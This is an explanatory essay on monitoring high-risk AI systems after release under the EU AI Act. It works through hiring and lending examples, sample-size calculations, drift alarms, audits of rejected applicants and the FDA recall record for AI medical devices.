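The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts significant drops in accuracy among incidents and malfunctions. A malfunction includes any failure to reach the performance stated in the technical documentation, so a system's performance after release is judged against the provider's own test results. However, providers have to report only *serious* incidents. For fundamental rights, the Commission would count only infringements that interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

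Article 3(49) doesn't mention scale, but the Commission adds it because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. Discrimination in hiring, however, consists of individual rejections, and its scale becomes visible only when someone analyses many of them together. A provider that never does this analysis can honestly say that it knows of no serious incident. Reporting under Article 73 therefore mainly passes on what monitoring has already found.

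The draft guidance would give deployers 24 hours to inform the provider of a serious incident. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer would take over the provider's reporting duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, the consultation ran until 7 November. Latvijas Banka still lists the guidance as a draft.

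Providers supervised by the AI Office report to it, while others report elsewhere. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, because medical device law already has a reporting system for injuries.

When a provider has reason to think its system no longer conforms, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes the system back from deployers or puts it out of use.

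### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

Suppose the hiring tool was 95 percent accurate in its test, and the provider wants to notice if accuracy falls to 92 percent. As with the confidence intervals for the original test, it has to allow for chance. It might accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of noticing a real fall (known as 80 percent power). The number of cases it needs is approximately:

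*n* = [*z*<sub>α</sub>√(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) + *z*<sub>β</sub>√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))]² / (*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the old accuracy and *p*<sub>1</sub> the new one. For a one-sided 5 percent risk, *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.645, and for 80 percent power, *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.842. This gives (0.359 + 0.228)² / 0.0009, or about 380 cases with known right answers. If the fall affects only a group that makes up 5 percent of applicants, about 7,700 applications have to pass through the tool before that many come from the group:

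| Fall in accuracy | Cases with known outcomes | Applications needed if the group is 5% of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 90% | 150 | 3,000 |
| 95% to 92% | 380 | 7,700 |
| 95% to 94% | 3,100 | 62,000 |

An employer with 1,000 applications a year would take nearly eight years to receive 7,700. A provider that combined the results of 50 such employers could reach that number in about two months. But if accuracy fell to 75 percent at one employer and stayed the same at the others, the combined figure would fall only from 95 to 94.6 percent, too small a drop to notice. The provider therefore also needs to check each employer separately, although those checks will detect only large failures.

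Frequent checks also raise the risk of a false alarm. If each monthly check has a 5 percent risk of one, a tool that hasn't changed has a 46 percent chance of triggering at least one in a year. Dividing the 5 percent across the 12 checks keeps the risk for the whole year at about 5 percent, but the provider then needs about 720 cases per check instead of 380.

The law also restricts pooling data on some groups. Few employers know their applicants' ethnicity. Article 4a, added in July 2026, lets deployers of high-risk systems process such sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but doesn't oblige them to. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data, so fifty employers couldn't send the provider each applicant's ethnicity. Each employer could probably count the errors per group and send only the totals, as long as the totals didn't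 identify anyone.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The calculation assumes that someone learns the right answer for each case, but an employer learns how well applicants perform only if it hires them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the system's decisions determine which cases get a label.

With the lenient cutoff, the tool shortlisted 150 of 1,000 applicants, 90 of them suitable, and missed 10 suitable people. Suppose the labour market changes and the tool now shortlists only 100 people, 60 of them suitable. The employer interviews everyone on the list and finds, as before, that 60 percent are suitable. But the tool now misses 40 suitable people instead of 10, and the employer interviews none of them.

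Lenders have the same problem with people they turn down, and they also have to wait to learn whether borrowers default. Suppose that takes two years and a bank decides 2,000 loan applications a month. By the time the first outcomes arrive, the bank has decided another 48,000 applications. It has plenty of cases, but their outcomes show how the model performed two years ago. Missed payments in the first few months are an earlier sign, though some of those borrowers recover and others default much later.

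Employers may also delete logs before late outcomes are known. The minimum period for keeping logs is six months, so they may be gone by the time of a new employee's first annual review. Nobody could then compare the review with the tool's original assessment. The plan should therefore set a longer period where data protection law allows it.

### Substitutes for known outcomes

An input drift alarm compares new applications with those in the original test, and needs no outcomes. One common measure, especially in credit scoring, is the population stability index:

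PSI = Σ (*a*<sub>*i*</sub> − *e*<sub>*i*</sub>) × ln(*a*<sub>*i*</sub> / *e*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of cases in category *i* during the test, and *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share now. If photographed CVs rise from 5 to 20 percent of applications, the index is 0.15 × ln(4) − 0.15 × ln(0.80/0.95), or 0.23. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 is worth checking, and a value above 0.25 indicates a major change.

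An alarm that detects changes in the inputs can sound when nothing is wrong, for instance when graduates apply in autumn and the tool handles their applications well. It can also miss a change in the right answers if the inputs look the same, as when applicants start using a language model to write their covering letters. It monitors only the features that someone chose to measure.

Output alarms have similar limits. An output alarm would have gone off at once when the tool's shortlist shrank from 150 to 100 people per 1,000, because chance alone rarely moves that number by more than about 25. But the alarm can't show whether the tool has got worse or fewer suitable people have applied.

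Assessors could detect the decline by auditing a random sample of 150 applications that the tool rejected, labelling each one without knowing the tool's result. They would expect to find about two suitable people at the original error rate and six or seven after the decline. If finding five or more counts as an alarm, the audit has an 80 percent chance of detecting the decline and a 3 percent chance of a false alarm. At 15 minutes per application, the audit takes about 38 hours.

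Having assessors audit a sample of rejected applicants is the best substitute for hiring them, and it is cheap enough for a provider to repeat every month. It still misses problems in small groups, since a sample of 150 might include only seven or eight people from a group that makes up 5 percent of those rejected, but the provider can take extra cases from such groups. The audit also reproduces any mistakes the assessors share. It hardly works for loans, because an assessor cannot tell from an application whether the person would have repaid.

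Complaints cost the provider almost nothing and can reveal failures that nobody thought to measure. For example, an applicant might learn that the tool overlooked a driving licence listed on page two. Article 86 should help, because it entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. But people who complain are not a random sample. Ten complaints might come from ten errors or from a thousand, and an absence of complaints is weak evidence that a tool works.

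### The record in medicine

The best evidence on monitoring in practice comes from AI medical devices in the United States, where manufacturers have had to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions for decades. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, linked to a set of 823 devices. Four of the 20 product categories accounted for 82 percent of the reports. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the 943.

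Those two products weren't necessarily the worst, since their manufacturers may have been more diligent about reporting. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review of AI safety in healthcare, likewise found no single estimate of AI-related harm that took the amount of use into account.

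The individual reports were often poor. Babic and colleagues found that none gave the location of the event, 32 percent lacked its date, and 73 percent didn't indicate whether a health professional had made the report. Two reports recorded deaths, but the text of both indicated that the device had not caused them. The only two reports about a platform for monitoring patients remotely described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

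Reports on single cases can't capture many of the ways AI fails. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80 percent chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The device is badly wrong, but a doctor with one healthy patient can't tell, because a patient with an 80 percent chance of having the disease may still be healthy. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers also submit quarterly updates on performance and on changes in the conditions of use.

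*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024 and matched them with American adverse event reports and with safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, half of them more than 458 days after authorisation.

| Reports or notices found | Devices | Later recalled |
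|---|---|---|
| In at least one database | 77 | 21 (27%) |
| In neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

A device with a report or notice was ten times as likely to be recalled as a device with neither, but just over half of the recalled devices had neither. The databases may provide even less early warning than these figures suggest, because manufacturers publish safety notices to announce corrective action, and some notices may therefore be part of the recall itself. Many of the problems also had little to do with AI, since 29 of the 43 recalled devices combined software with hardware.

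No comparable record exists for hiring tools. Such a record would probably be worse, because doctors often see what happens to a patient after a wrong diagnosis, while recruiters rarely hear from rejected applicants again.

### Can monitoring make up for limited testing?

Supporters of early release can argue that monitoring makes up for what a test can't show, such as very rare failures or the effect of later changes in the world. If authorities required evidence about these before release, they would keep out good systems along with bad ones.

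Monitoring can make up for weak testing only if it detects the failures that testing missed. It would not have revealed the 40 missed applicants unless someone had checked the rejections, and it produced no recorded signal for half of the recalled medical devices. Weak testing may also leave more failures for monitoring to find. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers recalled 7.8 percent of devices without a clinical performance study, compared with 2.6 percent of those with one. The difference was much smaller and quite uncertain after they adjusted for other features, so this is only modest evidence.

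Critics object that monitoring detects failures only after they have affected people. Participants in a real-world trial have to consent, but applicants assessed by an approved tool don't. In the earlier example, the provider needs 7,700 applications to notice that accuracy for a small group has fallen to 92 percent. By then, about 11 more people in that group have received a wrong result than if accuracy had not fallen. If 7,700 applications arrive every month and outcomes take a year to become known, the number is closer to 150.

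Defenders of monitoring can fairly reply that somebody would have judged those applicants anyway, perhaps a recruiter whose mistakes nobody records. Some failures also arise only after release, and if monitoring didn't find them late, probably nobody would find them at all.

The objection is strongest when a larger or better test would have exposed the failure, because the provider saved money on testing and applicants were harmed as a result. It is much weaker when the labour market changes in a way no test could have covered. In both cases, a provider can reduce the harm by selling the tool to a few employers first and auditing its rejections every month before expanding. If an audit of 150 rejections finds five or more suitable people, the employer should have recruiters reread all 900 or so applications the tool rejected while the jobs are still open.
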